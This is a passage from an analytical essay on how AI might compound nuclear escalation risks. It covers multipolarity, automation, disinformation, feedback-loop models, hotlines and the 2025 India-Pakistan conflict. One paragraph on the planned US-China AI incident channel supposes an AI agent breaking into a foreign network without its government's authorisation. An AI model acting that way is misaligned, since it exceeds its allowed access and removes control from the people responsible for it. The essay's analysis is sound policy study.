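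These are reasons a state might automate, not evidence that any state has. Johnson himself notes that China keeps strict central control and that there is no evidence it has delegated launch authority in advance. Fear of a coup could also discourage automation, because a ruler who distrusts his generals may also distrust the engineers who write the software, especially if they could change it without his knowledge.

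AI could be dangerous even if only the stronger side adopts it. Johnson thinks a better command system could outweigh a larger number of missiles. The weaker side would then have reason to fear that its rival could see and decide faster. Even without AI of its own, it might respond by giving launch authority to local commanders or keeping weapons on alert.

If the weaker side adopts AI, it may have fewer launches to train on and less experience of its own false alarms. A new warning system that produces one serious false alarm a year on average, at random times, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of operating for three years without one, so a few years without a false alarm are weak evidence that a system is reliable. The satellite system that gave the Soviet warning centre a false alarm in 1983 was new, and China's officers must also learn the weaknesses of their new satellites.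 Better warning could still make China safer if it convinced leaders that they would not be caught by surprise and could safely wait.

### Russia's different idea of deterrence

States can also misunderstand each other because they mean different things by deterrence. In Western usage, it usually means threatening a response so that an opponent decides not to act. Zatsepina explains that the Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". It includes active steps to limit an opponent before or during a conflict, and combines nuclear threats with conventional weapons, diplomacy and information operations. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also emphasises keeping an opponent unsure of the scale, time and place of retaliation.

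Misread signals could cause inadvertent escalation even if every system worked as designed. Suppose Russia moves missiles and jams communications to persuade NATO to back down. An analyst, or software built on Western assumptions, might mistake these steps for preparations for an attack. NATO might then put its own forces on alert. Russia could take the alert as proof that it had not done enough to restrain NATO, and might step up the actions that had caused the alarm.

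Zatsepina argues that AI is likely to amplify such misunderstandings. A flawed assumption built into software may reach many users and look more objective than a colleague's opinion. She also describes the Russian idea of "reflexive control", shaping the information an opponent receives so that he chooses what Russia wants. This requires knowing how the opponent thinks. A signal meant to worry a general might have a much larger effect on software he relies on, and Russia might not know he uses it.

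Some evidence points to Russian interest in using such software for nuclear decisions. In 2021, experts at a Defence Ministry research centre wrote that AI should help officials analyse the military and political situation when they consider using strategic nuclear forces, but that officials should keep the final decision. This shows what some specialists wanted, and Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has installed.

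Her argument is conceptual, and software could also reduce the problem. Developers could give a model Russian doctrine and ask how a Russian planner would explain a given action, which might turn up an explanation that a hurried Western analyst would miss. Jensen and colleagues found that language models give different countries different advice, but did not establish whether the models understood any of those countries correctly. Researchers could test this use by having teams interpret the same Russian action with and without a model's advice, and having specialists on Russia judge the answers.

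### Whether more deterrents make states more cautious

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons encourage caution, because leaders can easily see what a nuclear war would do to their countries. Zatsepina quotes his conclusion that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero". If he is right, a new nuclear power creates another pair of states that could fight a nuclear war, but also makes both states more cautious.

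In the earlier example, one hostile pair has a 1 per cent annual risk of a dangerous misreading. For six pairs to be no more dangerous in total, caution would have to reduce the risk in each to about 0.17 per cent, a cut of about five-sixths. It might do so between distant states with secure weapons and good communications, but this is harder to believe of neighbours with only a few minutes' warning.

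No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war, which supports Waltz's argument. India and Pakistan did fight in 2025, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says their conflict challenges the logic of deterrence. But both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, as Waltz would expect.

Waltz's theory is also mainly about wars that leaders choose. Fear of nuclear war may persuade a president to check an alarm again, but it does not fix a faulty sensor. Fear can also make an accident more likely if it leads a government to keep more weapons ready to fire. Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear near-accidents drew on normal accident theory, debated Waltz for years and argued that military organisations are often less careful than their leaders want.

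Both could be partly right, since nuclear weapons may have made large wars between India and Pakistan less likely while creating a risk of nuclear war that did not exist before. For unintended escalation, it matters more whether a new nuclear power creates new pairs of hostile nuclear states, and how well those pairs can manage a mistake. Zatsepina applies Waltz's question to AI and concludes that more AI would not bring more stability under current conditions. She argues that most of the proposed benefits depend on transparent software, shared rules and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals usually lack.

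### Hotlines and the US-China AI channel

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline lets a government explain an event that its rival cannot interpret, but only if the rival answers and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 1995, Norway warned Russia about its rocket, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews.

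Most such links connect only two governments. In a crisis involving the United States, China and India, each pair might exchange messages without knowing what the third had heard. A reassurance to one could alarm another. For example, if Washington told Beijing that it would stay out of a border war, India might feel it had to deter China alone.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

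The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could be useful if an AI system did something its government had not ordered. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, for example, a prompt admission from Washington might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo names unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

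It is unclear whether the channel would work this way in practice. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the first AI dialogue took place within trade consultations. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) argues that the stronger presence of trade officials and companies allowed the leaders to address more concrete arrangements than in earlier summits. But trade officials do not run nuclear forces, so they would have to pass a warning quickly to the people who do. A rival might also suspect that a report of a runaway AI agent was an excuse for deliberate spying.

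The next exchange was due by November. Presidents Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no public report of the separate session for technical officials that SIPRI had expected. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (in Czech) says Trump told journalists that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement. Earlier in November, Bessent was still describing the incident channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

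On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin in the three countries' first summit. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) did not expect major agreements, but a three-way meeting suits a problem that two governments cannot solve alone. The three could begin with modest steps, such as notifying one another of missile tests and agreeing how to explain a launch that crosses another's territory. India and Pakistan, which were not part of the talks, would still need their own arrangements.

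## Do the factors add, multiply or reinforce themselves?

Johnson's claim that the four factors feed into one another combines several claims about particular links, some much better supported than others. The table lists a proposed link for each of the six pairs of factors and shows whether anyone has observed it, modelled it or only asserted it.

| Pair | How one might raise the other | Support |
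|---|---|---|
| Information complexity and automation | Analysts with too much data hand the sorting to software, which becomes one more system that others depend on | Observed in conventional intelligence, inferred for nuclear command |
| Information complexity and disinformation | Overloaded analysts miss forgeries, and forgeries add to the load | Asserted, with some support from research on overload |
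| Automation and disinformation | Officers trust software that has taken in false data, and their reliance gives rivals a reason to corrupt the data | Partly observed in experiments on wrong machine advice, asserted for real crises |
| Multipolarity and information complexity | More rivals mean more forces to watch and more suspects after an attack | Asserted |
| Multipolarity and automation | A state automates because it fears a rival's faster software | Asserted, though official advisers do voice the fear |
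| Multipolarity and disinformation | A provocateur has more states to impersonate | Provocation modelled for two rivals, effect of further rivals asserted |

The link from information complexity to automation has the best support. The US Navy has reported that its existing systems overwhelm it with data, according to the Modern War Institute essay, and armed forces already use software to cope. The fear of having slower software than an opponent is also real. The Arms Control Association's review of Johnson's book quotes an American commission on AI, which called facing AI-equipped opponents without using AI "an invitation to disaster." But this is advice, and it doesn't show that any state has automated its nuclear forces for that reason.

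Factors form a loop only if each affects the other. Multipolarity can worsen the other factors, but it is not part of a loop with them because forged videos and busy analysts do not create new nuclear powers. New technology might even restrain multipolarity. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggest that Ukraine's success with drones and other advanced conventional weapons may make other states less eager to acquire nuclear weapons.

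### Two reports from one source

Two factors can compound when one corrupts a source of information and the other hides the corruption. In the earlier example, a single alarm from a very accurate detector meant only a 9 per cent chance of attack. A second alarm from an equally accurate, independent detector raised the chance to about 99 per cent.

Suppose instead that the second detector draws on the same corrupted data as the first and repeats half of its false alarms. After the first alarm, the odds of an attack are about 0.099 to 1. The second detector reports 99 per cent of real attacks, so its alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99 divided by 0.5, or 1.98. If the detectors were independent, it would multiply them by 990. The new odds are about 0.196 to 1, a probability of about 16 per cent.

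A leader who assumes the detectors are independent will still be 99 per cent sure of an attack, even though there is actually an 84 per cent chance that both alarms are false.

To see why this is compounding, suppose that the leader orders a strike whenever an attack seems more than 90 per cent likely. In a million monitoring periods, the number of mistaken strikes would be:

| | Leader knows how the detectors are related | Leader assumes they are independent |
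|---|---|---|
| Detectors are independent | 1 | 1 |
| Second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 0 | About 500 |

Shared data cause no mistaken strikes if the leader knows about them, and assuming that the alarms are independent does no harm if they are. Together, the shared data and the false assumption cause about 500 mistaken strikes, although neither makes the other more common. A leader who rightly distrusts double alarms will also wait during the roughly 98 that are real, which is tolerable only if the country's nuclear forces can survive the attack.

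Something similar happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis, in a case Trinkunas and Lin take from Scott Sagan's research. A bear tried to get into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off an alert that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had started. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off. The alerts all came from the same bear, so treating each one as separate evidence would have overstated the evidence for an attack.

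AI could make shared errors harder to notice. Developers have few real nuclear crises to learn from, so they may train several tools on the same simulations. The tools could then make the same mistake even if they came from different companies and read different sensors. Johnson also proposes in the Modern War Institute essay that governments use social media as an independent check on their own crisis assessments. This works only if the posts and the assessments come from different sources. If an analyst took a false report from social media, finding it there again wouldn't confirm it.

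### How strong a loop has to be

A simple pair of equations shows when a loop matters. Let *x* be how much an armed force relies on automation and *y* how overloaded its analysts are, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

*x* = *a* + *by*

*y* = *c* + *dx*

Here *a* is the automation that the force would have without any overload, and *b* is how much automation each unit of overload adds. Similarly, *c* is the overload that would exist without automation, and *d* is how much overload each unit of automation adds. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

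*x* = (*a* + *bc*) / (1 − *bd*)

as long as *bd* is below 1. Each trip around the loop passes on a fraction *bd* of the previous increase, so the increases shrink and the total settles. If *bd* is 1 or more, the increases never shrink, and *x* rises until something outside the equations stops it.

Suppose *a* and *c* are both 0.02. If *b* and *d* are both 0.5, *x* settles at 0.04, not much higher than the 0.03 it would reach if overload raised automation but automation did not raise overload. If *b* and *d* are both 0.9, *x* settles at 0.20. Showing that two factors influence each other therefore does not show that the effect is large, or that it runs out of control.

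A loop does not automatically compound risks either. If the links *b* and *d* stay fixed, raising *a* and *c* together increases *x* by exactly the sum of their separate effects. Compounding appears when the links get stronger. Raising only *b* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases *x* by about 0.03, and raising only *d* increases it by about 0.015, but raising both increases it by 0.16. AI would therefore be most dangerous if it made each side or system react more strongly to the other, rather than adding a fixed amount of risk.

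Nobody has measured *b* or *d* for any pair of factors. To do so for automation and overload, researchers would have to put both on comparable scales, then change one and see how far the other moved. The aircraft-identification experiments measured how often individuals accept a machine's advice, not how an armed force responds to overload. Escalation is also hard to measure. Lin-Greenberg (2023) writes in *Evaluating Escalation* that defining and measuring it has become more complicated as cyber and drone warfare spread.

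A rough measurement might not help much. If researchers found that both coefficients were 0.9, give or take 0.05, *x* could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.40. *Just Like Yesterday?* argues that competitive pressures do not affect all nuclear states equally, so the values would also differ between countries.

The formula gives the level at which the loop settles but not how long that takes. If both variables start at 0.02 and the coefficients are 0.9, *x* reaches only about 0.09 after five rounds of reaction. Those five rounds could take decades if each one means buying new software, or an afternoon if each one means raising an alert level.

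### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines the idea of a loop between two governments, in which an initial chance of surprise attack grows through a "multiplier" effect because each side fears what the other fears. Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to.

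The fear can grow only if three conditions hold. Striking first must be better than being struck first, or fear would give no reason to attack. There must also be some danger that does not come from mutual fear, such as a faulty warning system or a reckless leader. If each government knows that the other prefers peace and cannot make a mistake, both can expect restraint, and there is no initial danger for fear to multiply. Finally, a frightened government must respond in a way that makes its own attack more likely, and its rival must notice.

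Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players could fall into this trap, and warning systems give them a way to do so. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he explains that a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, reducing one usually increases the other.

Suppose that a frightened government tells its officers to report weaker signals. It is now less likely to miss an attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival therefore has more reason to fear a mistaken attack and lowers its own standard of evidence. The same formula applies if *x* and *y* are now each side's chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis. A 2 per cent chance on each side becomes 4 per cent with coefficients of 0.5, and 20 per cent with coefficients of 0.9.

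Real leaders may not respond so smoothly. A government that would strike only if it thought an attack was 80 per cent likely would not react to a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, but a rise from 79 to 81 per cent could lead it to strike. The coefficient would then be zero most of the time and very large near the threshold, so observers would learn little from years of calm about how the government would behave in a severe crisis.

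*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) uses reciprocal fear to illustrate how psychology and emotion shape crises. Schelling asked the broader question of whether rational leaders can also be caught in a spiral of fear. If they can, governments have to change the weapons and warning systems that make a quick attack seem sensible. Calmer leaders and better training might prevent a spiral caused by panic alone.

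### Overload, automation and still more data

In one possible feedback loop, information overload encourages automation, automation leads to more data, and more data adds to the overload. The experience of American intelligence suggests that overload does encourage automation. Automation also plausibly leads to more data, because a military that can search a million images automatically has a reason to collect that many, and the software produces its own alerts, summaries and probability estimates.

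The last step in the loop is the weakest, because more data does not necessarily mean more work for people. Suppose new software removes 90 per cent of incoming material before it reaches an analyst. If the amount collected triples, the analyst sees 30 per cent as much as before; if it grows twentyfold, twice as much. The loop closes only if collection grows faster than filtering improves, and no published figures show that this has happened in nuclear warning.

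The loop could still do harm if the analyst's workload fell. People who check less raw data lose practice at it, which SIPRI calls operator deskilling, and may then need the software even more. Automation and lost skill could keep reinforcing each other while everyone felt less overloaded, and the problem would be hard to notice until the software failed.

Either version would probably develop over years, as armed forces buy equipment and train staff, so a government would have time to measure the trend and reverse it. The effect on war is also uncertain, since overload may slow leaders down instead of making them bolder.

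### Fear, faster postures and automation

The other possible feedback loop is more dangerous because it ends by increasing fear. A state that fears a disarming attack adopts a faster nuclear posture. This leaves less time for decisions, so the state automates more of them. The automation frightens its rival, which speeds up its own forces, and this frightens the first state further.

Fear seems to affect nuclear posture. Trinkunas and Lin say that a state whose nuclear forces became vulnerable might plan to launch on warning, lower its threshold for nuclear use, plan to destroy enemy weapons first, or authorise field commanders to launch if they lose contact with the capital. China's new silos and warning satellites fit this pattern, although China may have other reasons for building them.

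Launch on warning almost by definition leaves less time to decide. Giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons lets more people start a nuclear war with less information, but it does not shorten the time available.

A state under time pressure could automate, but it could also build forces that can survive an attack, accept a slower response or hire more analysts. Governments that have promised to leave the launch decision to humans can still automate warning, so time pressure more plausibly leads to software that assesses an attack than to software that orders a response.

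The step from one state's automation to its rival's fear is the weakest link, because outsiders can rarely see the software. For example, fear of losing its leaders in a first strike gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its semi-automatic Perimeter system, but it kept the system secret, so American leaders had no reason to speed up their own forces in response.

However, keeping AI use secret does not always stop a rival from fearing it. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising. The British survey experiments offer mixed support, since automation clearly raised the perceived risk of accidental nuclear use among the public but not among members of Parliament.

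This loop can also run without AI, since fear can lead one side to raise its alert level, which can frighten the rival directly. Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* describes how tension and short deadlines accelerate such spirals, and argues that AI leaves fewer options and less time to stop them. To blame AI for a spiral, researchers would therefore need to show that it was faster or stronger than it would have been with older technology.

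### What slows a spiral down

Some responses to danger reduce it, and the equations represent these with a negative coefficient. If *b* is 0.5 but *d* is −0.5, *x* settles at 0.024 instead of the 0.03 it would reach with no feedback. The same event can start both responses that increase the danger and responses that reduce it, so the outcome depends on which are stronger.

Doubt can make leaders cautious. Johnson notes that frightened people generally take fewer risks than people who are angry or want revenge. A crisis that produces only fear may therefore be partly self-limiting, while one that begins with a massacre or a humiliating attack may not be. Similarly, officers may trust software less after a false alarm, which makes the next false alarm less dangerous but the next true one easier to dismiss. Trinkunas and Lin say that such swings between too much distrust and too much confidence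 are common with new technology.

Better verification can interrupt either loop. Satellites can give officials more time to understand a crisis, and a country with many small satellites would be harder to blind by destroying a few. Trinkunas and Lin add that a country may learn more about an opponent's intentions by spying on its networks, although the opponent may mistake the spying for sabotage.

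Rivals can also help each other verify what is happening. Schelling (2005) argues in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that military cooperation with potential enemies can improve a country's own military position. For example, a state that lets its rival confirm that its bombers are still on the ground reduces the risk that the rival will attack out of fear. This kind of verification is harder to arrange for software than for bombers.

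Secure retaliatory forces may be the most useful remedy because they reduce the harm from several factors at once. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for *Air Force Magazine*, Schelling calls for forces that do not have to go off when "the lights start flashing". According to the magazine's introduction, forces able to survive would help against accidents, false alarms, pre-emptive attacks and attacks provoked by mischief. If leaders can safely wait, a corrupted sensor, a biased officer or a forged video is less likely to cause a launch.

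Schelling (1980) warns in *The strategy of conflict* that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual answers about disarmament. Suppose an attacker could destroy 95 per cent of a country's missiles. A country with 200 missiles would have 10 left on average, while a country with 20 would have one. A treaty that limited both sides to 20 missiles could therefore increase the temptation to strike first, unless the missiles also became harder to find or destroy.

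Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could give up its land-based missiles and rely on submarines and aircraft. It could then wait for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack before retaliating. Supporters of land-based missiles would reply that hundreds of silos force an enemy to plan an enormous attack, and that relying on submarines is risky if they become easier to detect. The proposal would slow the spiral only if the remaining forces were secure and American leaders believed they were.

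Governments may also not want mutual security. Trinkunas and Lin summarise the historian Francis Gavin's argument that the United States never fully accepted that enemy nuclear weapons should deter it, and that it planned during the Cold War for ways to win. A state with such plans has a reason to keep searching for its rival's submarines and missiles, which weakens the mutual security that would make both sides calmer.

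### The case that politics matters more

Some scholars think the debate overstates technology's role in escalation. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that new technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that would otherwise not happen. Technology is more likely to be an intervening variable, which helps a deeper cause lead to escalation. It is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient.

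On this view, leaders look for the means to escalate because they already want to, rather than wanting to escalate because they have the means. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, which draws on Talmadge's article to discuss India and Pakistan, similarly emphasises that the warring parties' intentions determine how escalation unfolds. However, three cases are a small sample, and none involved machine learning.

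In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) objects more broadly that analysts treat nuclear powers as interchangeable "black boxes" and ignore what each government wants. In his view, states mostly use technology to pursue aims they already had. He cites a database of international crises in which the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents, which suggests that political ambition strongly influenced when nuclear danger arose.

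Kroenig also disputes the idea that a threatened state must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. He calls this a false dilemma because a state has many options besides suffering a disarming attack or starting a nuclear war, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest option of all. He thinks the greatest danger is a regional war. New technology might convince Russia or China that it could seize a neighbour's territory before the United States could respond, and the resulting war could become nuclear. He recommends that the United States and its allies keep their technological lead and deny military technology to their rivals.

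His point about the false dilemma is a good reason to doubt that fear leads directly to nuclear use. But it is a weaker objection to the claim about a spiral, because milder steps such as dispersing missiles can still frighten a rival.

Kroenig's remedy depends on how other governments see the United States. He finds it extremely hard to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. China may not share that confidence, which could help explain its nuclear build-up. Kroenig also argues that obvious superiority can be more stable than equality, because both sides then know who would win. An advantage in software is seldom obvious, so it may produce the uncertainty that he regards as a cause of war. American restraint could invite aggression if he is right about the ambitions of America's rivals, but a growing American lead could make both sides less safe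 if the spiral theory is right.

Trinkunas and Lin reply to the sceptics mainly through psychology. Traditional deterrence theory assumes that leaders make roughly rational choices. Later research has found that people depart from rationality in large and systematic ways, especially when they are surprised or short of time, and new technology can create both conditions. Leaders who want peace could therefore still choose badly. Trinkunas and Lin thus answer the claim that intentions decide everything, but they do not show how much danger the technology adds.

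The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Johnson also writes in his article on inadvertent escalation that technology affects the causes of war through politics rather than through changes on the battlefield. Politics and technology could also compound each other. Suppose that in calm times two rivals have a 1 per cent chance of a crisis each year, and that 1 crisis in 1,000 leads to nuclear war. That is an average of 1 war in 100,000 years. Hostile politics that made crises ten times as common would raise the average to 10 wars over the same period, and technology that made each crisis three times as likely to lead to war would raise it to 3. Both together would raise it to 30, an increase of 29 wars, compared with 11 if their separate effects were added.

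The 1995 false alarm over a Norwegian rocket fits this picture, because it came when Russia's relations with the West were fairly good. The same alarm during a war might have been far more dangerous. Even if Talmadge is right that technology rarely causes escalation by itself, it could still make hostile politics much more dangerous. But technology and politics would then be compounding each other, which would not confirm that Johnson's four factors compound one another.

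The war in Ukraine gives the sceptics some support. Trinkunas and Lin report that the use of cyber operations, satellite intelligence and long-range precision weapons has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. They also note that the Biden administration seriously feared Russian nuclear use in late 2022. We cannot tell from the outcome of one war how much these technologies changed the odds.

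### What would count against the claim

A claim that factors "might" have "potentially" self-reinforcing effects is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for every outcome. The list of factors also varies from text to text. In a key passage of his 2023 article, Johnson names speed, information overload, tightly coupled systems and multipolarity, but not disinformation. He acknowledges in the article that his arguments are "mostly deductive", since there is little evidence about nuclear escalation. To test the claim, researchers would have to specify the factors and predict the size of the effect.

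Compounding would be the easier part to test. Researchers could give teams the same crisis with or without a forged report, and with or without an automated assessment. Suppose 10 per cent of teams escalated with neither, and 20 per cent with either one alone. Each factor would then add 10 percentage points, and if the effects simply added up, 30 per cent of teams would escalate with both. A result near 30 per cent would count against compounding, while 45 per cent would support it. Lin-Greenberg observes that existing studies often compare one new technology with traditional forces, a design that cannot show whether two factors compound.

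To have an 80 per cent chance of telling 45 per cent from 30 per cent by the usual statistical standard, the test would need about 230 teams in each of the four groups, or more than 900 in total. Researchers could recruit that many teams of students or run that many simulations with language models, but they could not recruit that many groups of senior officials. A smaller experiment that found no compounding would therefore be weak evidence against it.

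Testing for a loop requires several rounds. Researchers could show a team a false warning, measure whether the team moved its forces or relied more on software, and see whether the rival's response made the team more afraid. If each reaction were much smaller than the one before, the loop would exist but would soon fade. If the rival did not react to automation, there would be no loop through automation, even if both teams became more frightened for other reasons.

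Evidence from real armed forces could also count against the claim. The overload loop would look doubtful if a warning centre collected more data each year but its analysts had fewer reports to check and more time for each. The fear loop would look doubtful if a state openly automated part of its warning system and its rivals neither shortened their decision times nor raised their alert levels. Governments keep most of these records secret, so they could test both predictions long before outside researchers could.

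## Crises and war games in which several factors met

India and Pakistan have fought two short conflicts since 2019 in which several of Johnson's factors were present together. There are enough records and interviews from the second for researchers to follow some of the decisions. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis with one factor removed, but they can do this with a war game, although its players have nothing real at stake.

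### India and Pakistan in 2019

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed a group based in Pakistan and bombed what it called a terrorist camp there. Pakistan retaliated with air strikes the next day. It also shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, but soon released him.

During the 2019 fighting, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters by mistake. If India had blamed Pakistan, the accident could have become a reason for another strike. The crisis also damaged India's credibility. According to *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), political scientist Christopher Clary's reconstruction of the 2025 conflict, critics accused the Indian air force of exaggerating the damage from its 2019 strike. In 2025 the air force took care to release satellite images.

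### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false-flag operation. Pakistan proposed a neutral investigation, but India refused. Explaining the refusal, some former Indian officials told McClafferty (*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, 2026) that Pakistan had failed to act on India's evidence after the 2008 Mumbai attack.

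Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir with cruise missiles and other weapons. It chose places linked to militant groups and avoided Pakistani military targets. India says it used the military hotline to tell Pakistan that it would stop there if Pakistan did not escalate. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft, and Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four.

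That night Pakistan appears to have sent drones against 15 places in India. India responded the next morning with drones that attacked air-defence radars, including one in Lahore. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, from the American research institute NBR, reports that Pakistan attacked 36 locations on 8 May. The two countries had never before used drones against each other on this scale.

Just after midnight on 10 May, India intercepted what was probably a Pakistani ballistic missile about 130 kilometres inside Indian territory. Within hours, India struck at least 11 Pakistani sites, mostly airbases. One was Nur Khan, close to the capital and little more than a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan fired more missiles and larger drones at Indian bases, with little visible effect.

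At 7.30 that morning, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned. By then Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had apparently persuaded Pakistani leaders to seek a ceasefire. India did not take the first hotline call from Pakistan's director of military operations, but that afternoon the two countries agreed to stop fighting.

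The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan killed fewer than 200 people. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two countries since 1999, while McClafferty calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971.

### Why the two governments escalated

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military officers from both countries and compared their accounts with official statements and press reports. She concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate, although there were also risks of accidental and inadvertent escalation. Each government knowingly crossed old limits because it thought it could fight a limited conventional conflict without triggering a nuclear war.

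If both sides think nuclear weapons rule out all-out war, they may feel freer to fight smaller wars. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Many Pakistani experts reject this description, because Pakistan intends its nuclear weapons to deter large conventional attacks too.

The governments also disagreed about who had started the conflict. India saw its strikes on 7 May as a limited response to terrorism, while Pakistan saw them as the first act of aggression. On 8 May, India said it had replied in the same way and with the same intensity as Pakistan, but its targets included Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, while Pakistan had attacked much smaller places. A Pakistani who accepted India's account of the previous night could still have seen India's reply as an escalation.

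The interviews are better evidence about decisions than a count of false posts on social media, but the participants were mostly explaining what their own side had done, and often had not been present when the decisions were made. People who have lived through a crisis may also overstate how much control they had.

### What false reports changed

A great deal of false material circulated. Indian television reported the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi, neither of which had happened. An AI-altered video appeared to show Pakistan's chief military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. Days after the ceasefire, too late to affect the fighting, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted a fake front page of a British newspaper in parliament to praise the air force.

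The most consequential falsehood may have been an official denial, which required no AI. Pakistan's military spokesmen repeatedly denied the first drone attacks on India, so the Pakistani public saw India's counterattack as fresh aggression. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back. Johnson had warned in 2021 that a state might mistake a rival's response for unprovoked hostility. But Pakistan's leaders presumably knew what their own forces had done, so the denial could have influenced them only by increasing the pressure to retaliate. No published evidence establishes that it did.

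At about 1.45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's spokesman made another false claim, that India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian soil. The Stimson Center paper finds no evidence for this and suggests two explanations. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for using ballistic missiles, or it may have misread signs of the imminent Indian attack. If it misread the signs, then bad warning information affected an official statement, but that would not mean the information caused Pakistan's attack.

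Later that morning, according to an Indian journalist close to the government, a Pakistani officer used the hotline to raise fears of an imminent attack on Karachi's port. The false television reports might have contributed to this fear, and if they did, the call is their only known effect. But Pakistan also had a real reason to worry, because Indian warships were at sea in the region.

A rumour that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills could have been more dangerous. It drew on false posts about radiation leaks and on videos of doubtful origin, at least one of which came from another conflict. But Pakistan could check the site itself, and there is no sign that the rumour affected its decisions.

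Poor information may even have helped end the fighting. Pakistan agreed to seek a ceasefire before it could have assessed most of the damage from its last attacks. The damage was slight, and if Pakistan's leaders had known this, they might have felt obliged to try again. By the final night, events were so confused that neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate. Both sides stopped, though either could have used this confusion as a reason to continue.

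### Drones, warning and outside powers

India reportedly attacked Pakistan's radars with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones. Once launched, a Harpy can find and attack a radar without further orders, while an operator can steer a Harop and call off its attack. Commanders still chose when and where to send the drones. Autonomy therefore affected how India carried out the attack, but there is no public evidence that it influenced the decision to attack.

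Drones may have made further rounds of fighting easier, because neither government had to risk a pilot. But they may also have replaced more dangerous attacks, since there is no evidence that either side sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, and small drones did far less damage than cruise missiles.

According to Indian press reports, Pakistan used information overload as a tactic, hiding armed and surveillance drones among many cheap ones, which cluttered Indian radar screens and tested the defences. The tactic largely failed, as India's air defences, which combine data from many sensors and presumably automate some of that work, stopped most of the attacks. If automation helped, it probably reduced the pressure on India to escalate by limiting the damage.

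The strike on Nur Khan is the best candidate for inadvertent escalation. In a Reuters report republished by BusinessWorld, Dar said it "left us with no option but to retaliate", and Clary suggested the strike may have looked more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about attacks on their command system.

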